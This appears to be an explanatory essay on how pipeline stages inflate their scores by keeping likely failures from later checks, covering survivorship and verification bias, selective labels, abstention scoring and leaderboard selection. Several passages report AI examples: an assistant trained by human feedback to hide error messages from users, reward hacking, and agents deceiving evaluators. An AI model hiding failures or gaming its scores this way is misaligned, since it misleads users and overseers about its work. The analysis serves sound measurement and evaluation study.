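# How pipeline stages improve their own scores by keeping items away from later checks

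## How a stage can raise its score by choosing what gets checked

A pipeline is a series of steps that each handle an item and pass it on. Insurance claims, job applications, hospital patients and the outputs of AI systems all move through pipelines. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) uses the term "filtering pipeline" for a common design in which only the items that one step approves go on to the next. In hiring, for example, a first decision determines who gets an interview, the employer hires from among those people, and nobody learns how the others would have done.

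When an early step's rating depends on what a later step finds, the early step can raise that rating by doing better work or by not passing on items that would count against it.

A *stage* is a model, AI agent, department or person that handles items in a pipeline and passes them on. A *check* is a later test, review, audit or outcome record that shows whether an item got the right treatment. A *gate* is a stage that decides which items go on to a check, and *coverage* is the share of all incoming items that reach it. A *diverted item* is any item the gate keeps from the check, regardless of how or why. The *local score* is the number people use to judge or train a single stage, rather than the whole pipeline.

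### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 items arrive and 100 are defective. The check catches every defect in the items that reach it, and the stage's local score is the share of checked items that are sound. If the stage sends every item to the check, it scores 90%.

Suppose the stage can identify risky items, though imperfectly, and sends only the 800 safest. Those contain 20 defects, so 780 of the 800 pass and the score rises to 97.5%. The 200 diverted items hold the other 80 defects, which nobody finds. The stage has fixed nothing, whereas to reach 97.5% with every item sent, it would have had to fix 75 of the 100 defective ones.

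| What the stage sends | Coverage | Defects the check finds | Local score | Defects nobody finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 100% | 100 | 90% | 0 |
| 800 items at random | 80% | about 80 | about 90% | about 20 |
| The 800 safest items | 80% | 20 | 97.5% | 80 |
| The 800 riskiest items, if the other 200 are all sound | 80% | 100 | 87.5% | 0 |

Three of the four rows have the same coverage but very different scores. A stage raises its score by withholding the items likely to fail, so the better it identifies them, the more it gains. Withholding items at random doesn't raise the score on average.

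The score also depends on how diverted items are counted. The 97.5% assumes that they drop out of the calculation. If they counted as failures, the stage would get 780 out of 1,000, or 78%, and diverting them would hurt its score. If they counted as successes, the score would be 98%. Such rules can go unnoticed in software. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case on HAL, a public leaderboard for AI agents, where the grading code examined only episodes that the agent had transferred or the simulated user had closed, and stored the rest as failures. Correcting this raised one system's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 and closed its gap to a rival. A rule that dropped the ungraded episodes could instead have inflated scores.

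### Routes around the check

An item can miss the check in several ways, most of them familiar from ordinary life:

- The stage reclassifies it. A school gets a weak pupil certified as disabled, and the official average leaves that pupil out.
- The stage delays it past the measured window. A repair shop leaves its worst job on the shelf until the month's customer survey has gone out.
- The stage closes it. A help desk marks a complaint as resolved before the customer has tried the fix.
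- The stage declines to answer. A quiz player whose rating is the share of answers that were right passes on every hard question. In an AI model this is *abstention*.
- The stage hides the evidence of failure. A cook bins the burnt tray before the head chef comes round.

The school example has a real counterpart in Chile, where the results of a national test affect teachers' bonuses and can lead to a school's closure. A school's official results exclude pupils with certified disabilities. According to Bennett, Neilson and Rojas Souyet (2026) in *Beyond Exclusion*, the authorities found in 2011 that roughly half of the certificates did not comply with the regulations. From 2012 they validated the certificates and narrowed the grounds for exemption, and exemptions fell in every grade. The study concludes only that some manipulation may have taken place before the change. That caution seems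 right, because stricter paperwork can also deter people with valid claims.

Cancelling a train closes the item early, because a cancelled train cannot arrive late. NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025) relayed a report by the weekly *Der Spiegel* that senior managers at Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, had allegedly approved the cancellation of long-distance trains to raise its punctuality figures, which exclude cancelled trains. The company denied embellishing its data and said the report rested on chat messages between dispatchers, not on the data behind the statistics. Counting cancellations separately is sensible if readers look at both figures. The Kompetenzcenter Integraler Taktfahrplan NRW, a timetable-planning body, openly states that cancellations of regional trains in North Rhine-Westphalia do not affect punctuality because they are a separate criterion.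 *Deutsche Bahn* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX, reported that 8% of the company's long-distance trains were wholly or partly cancelled in the first half of 2026. This figure shows how many trains punctuality statistics can miss, but not why they were cancelled.

### Poor work, tampering and triage

A stage that does bad work and lets the check see it is not diverting anything. In the example, the stage that sends all 1,000 items has all 100 defects counted against it, so its 90% score is accurate. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of whether AI agents mislead their users, similarly does not count a failed task, a tool error or a changed plan as deception if the agent reports it faithfully. A gate can also withhold the wrong items through misjudgement. Bower and colleagues imagine an applicant who could do the job well but has a bad résumé because they never had guidance on how to write one.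 The employer loses a good candidate, but no score needs to have improved as a result. Later stages cannot always repair the loss, because they can choose only from what reaches them.

Altering the check is different from diverting items away from it. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the example of a teacher who changes test scores, which raises the scores without improving learning. In that case the item reaches the check but the reading is false, whereas with diversion all the readings can be true.

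Falsifying a reading and diversion often occur together. In *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019) studied four hospitals with a target of admitting, discharging or transferring 95% of emergency patients within six hours. Staff sometimes falsified the reading by recording patients as gone while they were still in the department. They also moved patients who were close to the limit into short-stay units, where the time limit no longer applied, which is diversion. Both are forms of *gaming*, which means making a measured result look better without improving what it is meant to measure. In AI systems, gaming is usually called *reward hacking*, which means earning a high training or test score in a way the designers did not intend.

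Legitimate triage is the hardest of the three to tell from diversion, because it also withholds items from checks. Checks take money and time, so few pipelines can check everything. A gate that served the whole pipeline would normally spare the safest items and send the doubtful ones to be checked, as in the last row of the table. Its local score would then be 87.5%, lower than if it had not sorted the items at all. A manager who looked only at local scores would rate this gate below the one that let 80 defects through.

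Judging a gate requires knowing what happens to the items it withholds, as well as which items they are. Suppose it pulls out the same 200 risky items and hands them to an experienced inspector, who finds the 80 defects. This is *escalation*, passing an item to a human or a stronger reviewer instead of settling it, and it may be what the pipeline needs. The automated check still shows 97.5%, because only the handling of the withheld items has changed.

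At one of the New Zealand hospitals, patients referred by a family doctor went straight to a short-stay unit. The hospital counted them as emergency visits although emergency staff had not cared for them, and each one added an easy success to its total. Tenbensel and colleagues accept sending these patients straight to the unit as proper clinical practice, but still class it as gaming of the target because of how the hospital counted them.

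### Why nobody has to intend it

Tenbensel and colleagues note that scholars disagree on whether gaming requires a motive. Some define it by behaviour alone, while others include the aim of gaining a strategic advantage. The behavioural definition is more useful for pipelines because a policy of diverting items from later checks can develop without anyone choosing it for that purpose, even though words such as "gaming" and "hiding" suggest intent.

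Selecting models by score can by itself produce a stage that keeps items away from a later check, even if neither the model nor the company intends it. Imagine a company that tries ten screening models and keeps the one with the best local score. Nine send every item to the check and score 90%. The tenth has a quirk that makes it set aside unusual items, which are more often defective, and it scores 97.5%. The company keeps the tenth, believing that it produces better quality.

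Training can produce the same outcome through many small steps. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards what they prefer. In their example, an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages to where the user never sees them. A log without errors could then mean that the assistant left the system untouched, or that the installation failed and the assistant hid the message. If the human rater reads clean logs optimistically, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

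Lang and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where what happened fully determines what the rater sees. If training on such feedback settles on a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is worse than the best available, that policy must make its performance look better than it is, sacrifice some actual performance to make a good impression, or both. The proof compares the rater's beliefs with what happened and requires no assumption about the model's motives.

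In organisations, the pressure to game a measure often comes from senior managers. In the New Zealand hospitals, their strategies explained high levels of gaming better than the motives of frontline staff did. One staff member described colleagues scanning patients out before they had left, and called the practice "quite unsafe".

### What this adds to Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Formal treatments usually trace this failure to the gap between the measure and the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) writes the goal as G = M + ξ, where M is the metric and ξ is the discrepancy. It models hard optimisation by examining G only in cases where M exceeds a rising threshold. In the "strong" version of the law, G falls to its lowest value as M rises.

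In the worked example, all 800 of the check's verdicts are correct, so ξ is zero for every item it examines. The error comes from using the average of those verdicts to describe all 1,000 items when the measured stage controls which ones are checked. This is closest to the adversarial mechanism, one of the four that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, in which an agent with its own goals acts on the cases before the regulator applies the metric.

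A more accurate check would not correct the score here, though it is a natural remedy for an ordinary faulty metric. The check in the example is already perfect, and the score is still 97.5%. Only information about the other 200 items would help.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Experiments with models in training come closest to showing cause, because the researcher can know both the true result and the visible one. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's evaluation error as its observed return minus its true return. In the worked example, that would be 97.5% minus 90%, or 7.5 percentage points. Experimenters can change the reward or what the evaluator sees, then measure how the gap changes. But the paper's tests used models of 4 to 8 billion parameters in role-play, search and simulated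 shopping, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in commercial use.

The most useful evidence about finished AI agents is the log of what they did. In *AgentDecept*, an auditor compares each agent's report with this log. The comparison can show that a report was misleading, but the auditor is itself a language model and can err, so the study states how many attempts received a clear verdict and counts abstentions separately from cases judged honest. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), on failures of agents that use tools, likewise reports that 2,062 of 2,073 episodes in its additional experiments received a score. The 11 missing episodes could hardly have changed the overall results. Experiments that link several agents in a chain can also compare each stage's local score with the quality of the final output.

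Routine records cover far more cases than any experiment and come from places where the stakes are real, but they don't show why people acted as they did. A cluster of hospital stays that end just inside a time limit may mean falsified times, hurried transfers or better organisation, so Tenbensel and colleagues used 68 interviews alongside the hospital data. Bennett and colleagues could compare Chile's real test with a trial version that has no consequences for schools. On real test days, attendance fell by about 7 percentage points among the weakest second-graders and rose by about 3 among stronger ones. Neither group's attendance changed on trial days. This contrast links the shift to the stakes, although the weaker pupils' absences faded out by sixth grade.

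In the Chilean data, overall attendance was about one percentage point higher on test days than usual, so a ministry that watched only the total would have missed the change in the mix of pupils. Low attendance, in turn, isn't always a sign of manipulation. The study's prediction model flagged about 20% of schools as apparently strategic, but its results also suggested that a flat penalty for attendance below 95% could punish many schools merely for the pupils they have.

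Studies of AI triage in daily use can show which cases a gate held back, and what happened to those cases if someone followed them up. Without that follow-up, the studies have the same blind spot they set out to measure. Official investigations can obtain internal messages, instructions, and testimony about who knew, which the other methods mostly cannot. They usually begin because something has gone wrong, so they are good evidence that diversion happened in a particular place but poor evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

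## What a partial check can and cannot show

*Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed an earlier selection. In the standard example, the statistician Abraham Wald studied combat damage to aircraft for a research group at Columbia University during the Second World War. He had damage records only for the aircraft that came back.

Suppose enemy fire hits 100 bombers in the engine and another 100 in the fuselage, and 40 of the first group return and 95 of the second. An engine hit therefore brings down 60% of aircraft and a fuselage hit only 5%. Inspectors who see only the returning bombers count 40 damaged engines and 95 damaged fuselages, and may wrongly conclude that the fuselage needs more armour.

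The analyst can't correct this mistake using the returning aircraft alone. The analyst also needs to know how many aircraft were lost, and needs some assumption about where the hits fell on all the aircraft that took off. If the hits fell equally on both parts, the shortage of engine damage among the returning aircraft is evidence of how deadly engine damage is. Every correction for a partial check needs a fact or an assumption from outside the checked items.

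Unlike the bombers that returned, the funds that investment companies show the public are chosen deliberately. In fund incubation, a company starts several funds privately and, after a trial period, opens some of them to investors. Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found that funds in incubation beat other funds by 3.5% after adjustment for risk, but that this lead disappeared once the funds had opened. According to *Watch out for fairy tale returns*, a Darden School of Business article on the same research, managers incubated almost 25% of new funds between 1996 and 2005. One firm had started about a dozen funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its public performance was mediocre.

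Companies selected funds on more than performance. Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, report that many of the funds companies released had done badly in incubation. Companies tended to launch these in categories that attract a lot of money. Items can pass a gate for reasons other than their score, so the bias in the published results may be smaller than selection by score alone would produce.

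### The best of many tries

Selection by score creates an apparent lead even among candidates of exactly equal quality. Suppose N candidates have the same true quality and each measured score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. On average the highest score exceeds the true quality by c × σ, where

c = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The power N−1 appears because the other N−1 candidates must all fall below the winner. The factor c is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so most of the gain comes from the first few candidates. If ten funds have no skill and their yearly returns vary by 5 percentage points, the best will beat the average by about 7.7 points in a typical year.

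In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. The researchers found that companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking.

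They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that may publish the higher of two scores can exploit that noise.

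The margins in this test were about ±21 points. If they are 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the formula gives an average gain of 6 points for the better of two equal variants, 17 for the best of ten and 22 for the best of 27. The published estimates differ much more widely. Singh and colleagues mention a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, which would need a σ of about 65, and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, which would need a σ of about 27. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread in their simulation arbitrarily, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of only about 5. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much the variants' scores spread, and the larger figures look too high if they are meant to describe luck alone.

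Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the best one is partly a real improvement. If true quality varies with standard deviation s and noise with standard deviation e, luck accounts for a share e² / (s² + e²) of the winner's expected lead. If s and e are equal, half of that lead is real. LMArena stressed this benefit and argued that the part due to luck fades as new users vote on the published model. It does fade, because the new votes played no part in selecting the model. LMArena announced that it would mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel.

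Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, had since reached $100 million in annualised revenue from a paid service that gives AI laboratories and other companies detailed analyses of performance. The laboratories that Arena ranks can therefore also be its customers.

Testing 27 variants of one model gives a company fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models would, because variants tend to fail on the same questions. In a later statistical study, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that 27 such variants call for the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are. Outsiders don't know how many variants a company tried, so Yang and Chen ask how many it could have tried before its published lead stopped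 being convincing. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different ranking, one lead failed this test at three hidden variants, while another survived every adjustment they made. But 391 of the 394 leads they examined between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even without any hidden variants.

The winner of a fully public contest is also partly lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 models. They repeatedly drew random sets of tasks from the 500, ranked the models again on each set, and measured how far each new winner's score exceeded that model's score on the full test. From this they estimated that the leaders' 79.2% was about 0.9 percentage points too high. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. The researchers could make this correction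 because all 173 models' results were available. An outsider has no results to resample for variants that a company never publishes.

### When only the flagged cases get examined

Medicine's version of this problem is *verification bias*, the error in a test's measured accuracy that arises when mainly the cases it flags get a definitive examination. That examination may be expensive or risky, so doctors have good reason to spare patients whose first test looked normal.

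Suppose 10,000 people take a screening test and 100 of them are ill. The test flags 500 people, including 80 of the ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 420 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test's sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, is 80%. Its specificity, the share of healthy people it does not flag, is 9,480 out of 9,900, or 95.8%. If doctors examine only the 500 flagged people, they find 80 who are ill and 420 who are healthy. Because the test flagged everyone in both groups, the doctors calculate a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. The only familiar figure they get right is the share of flagged people who are ill, 16%, because it depends only on the people they examined.

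This gate correctly sends the doubtful cases to the check, but its measured sensitivity is still 20 percentage points too high. An inflated score therefore does not prove that a gate has held back the wrong items.

The usual remedy is a formula that Begg and Greenes published in 1983. It estimates the number of ill people separately among the flagged and the unflagged, and then adds the two. If F people are flagged and U are not, and if p and q are the shares of ill people among those examined in each group,

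sensitivity = F × p / (F × p + U × q).

In the example, F is 500, p is 16% and U is 9,500. But q is unknown because nobody examined any of the unflagged people, and it can't be calculated from the other three values.

Now suppose the doctors also examine a random 5% of the unflagged, or 475 people. On average, they find one ill person. Simply adding that person to the others would give a sensitivity of 80 out of 81, or 98.8%, which is barely better than before. The formula instead counts each of the 475 as 20 people, so the one ill person becomes 20 and the sensitivity is 80 out of 100, which is correct.

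The sample will not always give such a neat result. It has about a 36% chance of containing none of the 20 ill people, in which case the formula gives 100% again. If it contains exactly one, a 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity still runs from roughly 42% to 99%. The 5% sample therefore makes it possible to estimate the sensitivity, but only imprecisely, and a larger sample would give a more precise estimate.

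Choosing the sample at random matters as much as its size. If doctors choose the 475 unflagged people with the worst symptoms, they might find 10 of the 20 who are ill. The formula would scale these 10 up to 200 and give a sensitivity of 29%. It assumes that among people with the same test result, the ill are no more likely than the healthy to be examined. More elaborate versions can adjust for recorded symptoms, but not for a doctor's unrecorded hunch.

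*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of a heart scan in which the Begg-Greenes formula changed the sensitivity from 98% to 65% and the specificity from 13% to 67%. The uncorrected figures suggested that the scan missed almost no disease but gave false alarms for most healthy patients, while the corrected figures suggest that it is mediocre on both measures. How far to trust the 65% depends on whether the recorded information explains which patients went on to the definitive examination. The same question arises in studies of medical AI that leave negative results unverified.

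Another of their examples shows a partial remedy. In a study of lung scans, 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results, but only 57 of them had the definitive X-ray examination of the blood vessels. Researchers followed the other 74 for a year, looking for signs of a blood clot. A normal scan was right 91% of the time without those 74 patients and 96% of the time with them. The researchers concluded that the true figure lay between the two, probably nearer the higher one. A year without symptoms is weaker evidence than an examination, but here it narrowed the answer to a range of five percentage points.

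### Outcomes that exist only for cases let through

Doctors evaluating a medical test could in principle examine everyone, but some decisions prevent the outcome from ever happening. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed a crime on release. A bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid. *Selective labels* are outcomes known only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem, and *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied it to bail.

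Users of a model that learns from such data want to know how likely a defendant with certain characteristics is to reoffend, but the model estimates how likely such a defendant is to reoffend if a judge has already thought release safe enough. In the notation of *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), the model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) instead of P(Y = 1 | X), where Y is the outcome, X the recorded characteristics and D = 1 the decision that makes the outcome visible.

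One way around this, called contraction, uses the differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge handles 1,000 cases and releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 reoffend. A stricter judge with 1,000 comparable cases releases 800, of whom 70 reoffend. To test an algorithm, the researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 releases and removes the 100 that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. If 40 of those 100 reoffended, 50 reoffenders remain among the other 800. The algorithm therefore does better than the stricter judge at the same release rate, and the comparison uses only outcomes that occurred.

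Contraction requires the judges to have comparable cases, which in practice means that cases must be assigned almost at random. It can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge. It also assumes that the 100 defendants jailed by the lenient judge stay in jail, although an algorithm working alone might have released some of them. The count of 50 reoffenders therefore reflects the decisions of both the judge and the algorithm.

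*Inverse-probability weighting* needs only one gate. It weights each checked item by one divided by its probability of reaching the check, so kinds of items that seldom get through count for more. In the earlier pipeline with 1,000 items, suppose 500 are routine, with 10 defects, and 500 are unusual, with 90. The gate sends all the routine items and a random 300 of the unusual ones to the check, which finds 10 defects among the routine items and about 54 among the unusual ones, a defect rate of 8%. Each unusual item had a 60% chance of being sent, so each one checked gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The 54 defects then count as 90, and the estimated defect rate for all 1,000 items is 10%, which is correct.

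This calculation assumes that every kind of item has some chance of reaching the check. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that this often fails. In New Hampshire, for instance, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The calculation also assumes that, among items with the same recorded characteristics, whether the gate passes an item on is unrelated to whether it is defective.

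Now suppose the gate can detect hairline cracks that nobody records. It again sends all 500 routine items and 300 of the unusual ones, but the 200 it holds back are those with cracks. Those 200 contain 80 defects, so the check finds only 10 among the unusual items it receives. Weighting raises these 10 to about 17, which gives an estimated defect rate of 2.7% for all 1,000 items, though the true rate is still 10%. The analyst sees that the gate sent 60% of the unusual items, as before, and nothing in the records reveals the cracks.

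Contraction handles unrecorded information better, because when cases are assigned at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in ways nobody recorded. It fails when the unrecorded information also affects the assignment, as when a clerk steers the most worrying defendants to the strict judge. It also needs a lenient gate to start from, which many pipelines lack because they have only one gate or several that all apply the same rule.

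De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of the gaps with experts' judgement. When experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, the researchers assume the experts are right and record the predicted outcome as if it had happened. They tested this on child-maltreatment hotline records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. With the real data, the method made no difference to overall performance. With partly artificial data, in which the researchers knew the rejected cases were harmless, a model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on those cases, and a test on observed outcomes alone did not reveal the problem. The method suits honest and competent gates. It does not suit an audit of a gate that may be holding items back to protect its score, because it assumes the gate's consistent rejections are correct, which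 is what the auditor needs to check.

### Worst-case bounds

An analyst can calculate the best and worst cases without assuming anything about the missing items. In the worked example, the check finds 20 defects in 800 items and nobody examines the other 200. The 1,000 items contain 20 defects if all 200 are sound and 220 if all 200 are defective, so the defect rate lies between 2% and 22%.

If the check covers a share c of all items and finds a defect rate d among the items it covers, the overall defect rate lies between c × d and c × d + (1 − c). The width of this range is 1 − c, the share of items that were not checked, so at 80% coverage it is 20 percentage points whether there are a thousand items or a million. Only greater coverage or some knowledge about the diverted items can narrow it.

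Such knowledge can be modest. Suppose an engineer is sure that the items the gate diverts are at least as likely to be defective as those it sends on, and that at most half of the diverted items are defective. The 200 diverted items then contain between 5 and 100 defects, and the overall rate lies between 2.5% and 12%. Readers who doubt one of the engineer's claims can see how it affects the range and drop it, which is harder to do with a single corrected figure.

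The bounds also show when two stages can't be ranked. The selective stage's true share of sound items lies somewhere between 78% and 98%, so a stage that sends everything and scores 90% could be better or worse. Medical researchers sometimes report both extremes. In a study of appendicitis that Pavlou and colleagues discuss, 63 of 589 patients had no confirmed diagnosis, and the researchers calculated the scans' accuracy once as if all 63 had been ill and once as if none had.

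A range can still be enough for a decision. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that must be accurate and fair to two groups. Without restrictions on how the gate selected the cases, the data generally determine only a set of possible trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. A single answer requires the same two assumptions as inverse-probability weighting. But for particular measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes show that an existing algorithm is inferior whatever the missing outcomes were. They can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. A regulator could act on this without learning what happened to the people the gate rejected.

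### Scoring a model that declines to answer

A model that may abstain decides which of its own answers are checked. Two figures usually describe it: its accuracy on the questions it answered and its coverage, the share of questions it answered. These are hard to combine into one ranking, since a model with 97% accuracy at 80% coverage may be better or worse than one with 93% accuracy at full coverage.

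*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) proposes a *counterfactual score*, the accuracy a model would have had if it had been made to answer everything. In the paper's example, a company offers a free image classifier, which declines some images, and a paid version that never declines. A customer who can use only the free version wants to know how good the paid one is.

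Estimating this score requires assumptions like those for bail decisions, but one of them is much easier to meet. A judge sees a defendant's manner in court, which the records leave out. But if a classifier receives only an image, the evaluator has everything it received. As long as the test questions are independent of the training data, the decision to abstain can depend on the correct answer only through what the image shows.

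The estimate works only if every question has some chance of being answered. If a model always declines a certain kind of image, its visible answers don't show how well it would have done on those images. Choe and colleagues therefore need a model that abstains partly at random. Suppose a model answers 800 easy questions and gets 780 right. It also answers a random tenth of 200 hard questions and gets 12 of those 20 right. Each of the 20 represents ten hard questions, so the estimate for the hard questions is 120 right out of 200, and the estimated counterfactual score is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. If the model had declined all 200, the score could have been anything from 78% to 98%. Choe and colleagues suggest that safety-critical uses might need a rule forcing models to answer some of the questions they would otherwise decline.

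The right score depends on what happens after an abstention. The counterfactual score matters if someone may later use the hidden answers, for example as a backup when another system fails. If a specialist instead takes over every question the model declines, the model's bad guesses do no harm, and declining was the correct choice. Choe and colleagues mention an earlier measure by other researchers that counts an abstention as a success when the hidden answer would have been wrong. The two measures can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

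Radiology has a harsher convention, called "intention to diagnose", which counts an unclear scan as an error whether or not the patient is ill. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of heart scans in which this rule gave an accuracy of 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while more lenient treatments of the unclear scans gave between 0.96 and 0.99. The rule probably understates the scans' accuracy, but it removes any benefit from calling a difficult scan unreadable.

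### Retraining on what the gate let through

The discussion so far has assumed that the gate stays the same while someone tries to measure it. But in lending and similar fields, companies regularly retrain the model on its latest results. The model's own decisions determine which results exist, so an initial error can grow.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a small example, which can be pictured as a lender with two kinds of applicant. Nine in ten are of the common kind, one in ten is of the rare kind, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which ranges from zero to some maximum. At zero, the model treats everyone alike. The higher the number, the more the model favours the rare kind and the lower it rates the common kind. If the lender could see how every applicant would behave, training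 would set the number to zero.

Suppose the lender's number starts slightly above zero. The model then accepts only the rare kind of applicant, and all of them repay. Retraining on these loans pushes the number straight to its maximum, because nothing in the data counts against favouring the rare kind. The model now gives its lowest possible rating to 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, while the lender's records show that every loan was repaid. The maximum can be set as high as one likes, so there is no general limit on how far such retraining can go wrong. The example is artificial and can't be used to estimate how often real lenders end up in this position.

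The authors apply worst-case bounds during training. The model learns from the actual outcomes of accepted applicants and, for rejected ones, from the least favourable value in a range of possible repayment probabilities. They prove that the resulting model stays within a limited distance of one trained with full information, and that this distance shrinks as the lender rejects fewer people or narrows the range. In simulated lending, the method's results were close to those of training on everyone's outcomes. A range of 0% to 100% is always valid but guarantees little. The lender can narrow it using applicants accepted by earlier versions of the model, provided that people's likelihood of repaying changes little between versions.

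## When diverting items pays

If a stage's local score is the average result of its checked items, the stage gains by diverting any item it expects to do worse than that average. Suppose n items would reach the check with an expected average of A, and one of them has an expected result of p. Without that item, the expected average is

(nA − p) / (n − 1) = A + (A − p) / (n − 1).

Diverting an item raises a stage's score if p, the item's chance of being sound, is below A, the stage's average, and lowers it if p is above A. A stage that averages 97.5% therefore raises its score by diverting even an item with a 95% chance of being sound.

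Leaving an item out has the same effect on the score as sending it and recording a result of A, so leaving out an item that would certainly have failed raises the score. In the worked example, where 900 of 1,000 items are sound, repairing one defective item raises the score from 90% to 90.1%. Diverting that item raises it to 900 out of 999, or 90.09%, which is about nine-tenths of the gain from a repair. This fraction is always close to A, so the higher a stage's score is, the closer diverting a defective item comes to raising the score as much as repairing it would.

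Each diversion also raises the stage's average, which makes further diversions worthwhile. Suppose a stage handles equal numbers of three kinds of item, with a 99%, 95% and 80% chance of being sound. Its average is 91.3%, so only the 80% kind is below average and worth diverting. Without those items the average is 97%, so the 95% kind is now worth diverting too. Under this formula, diverting items keeps raising the score until only the safest kind is left. The stage then scores 99% on a third of its original items.

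*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the result. One language model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first model has higher accuracy on the questions it answers, but it correctly answers fewer than 5% of all questions, compared with 72% for the second. The second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions for which its confidence was highest.

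A stage that has to meet a target, rather than raise its average as high as possible, gains nothing from diverting more items once it meets the target. If 930 of 1,000 items pass and the target is 95%, the stage can meet it by repairing 20 failures or diverting 22.

### The price of declining

Any score that covers all items has to give a declined item some value, even if nobody chose that value. The model in the earlier example on abstention would get 780 of 800 easy questions right and 120 of 200 hard ones. Whether it should decline the hard ones depends entirely on the score.

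| Score | Answers all 1,000 | Declines the 200 hard ones | A declined question counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers as a share of all questions | 90% | 78% | a wrong answer |
| Right answers as a share of answered questions | 90% | 97.5% | the average of the answered ones |
| Share of all questions without a wrong answer | 90% | 98% | a right answer |
| +1 if right, −1 if wrong, 0 if declined | 800 points | 760 points | halfway between wrong and right |
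| +1 if right, −4 if wrong, 0 if declined | 500 points | 700 points | four-fifths of the way from wrong to right |

The last two rows are cases of a general rule that gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ,

which is above zero only if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 80% for λ = 4 and 90% for λ = 9. The model has a 60% chance on each hard question, so it should answer them when λ is 1 and decline them when λ is 4. At λ = 1.5 the threshold is exactly 60%, and both strategies earn 750 points.

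In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues trace the threshold to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. They note that Kalai and colleagues proposed such penalties in 2025 to stop language models from guessing, and that several groups have since used them in training.

With a fixed penalty λ per error, the threshold for answering doesn't rise as the model declines more questions. It does rise when the score is the average accuracy A on answered questions, because that is equivalent to setting λ at A/(1 − A). The penalty is then 9 points per error for a model averaging 90%, and 39 points once it averages 97.5%.

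If a person must handle each declined question, and the score drops by c points each time, the threshold for answering falls to (λ − c)/(1 + λ). With λ = 4 and c = 0.5, it is 70% instead of 80%.

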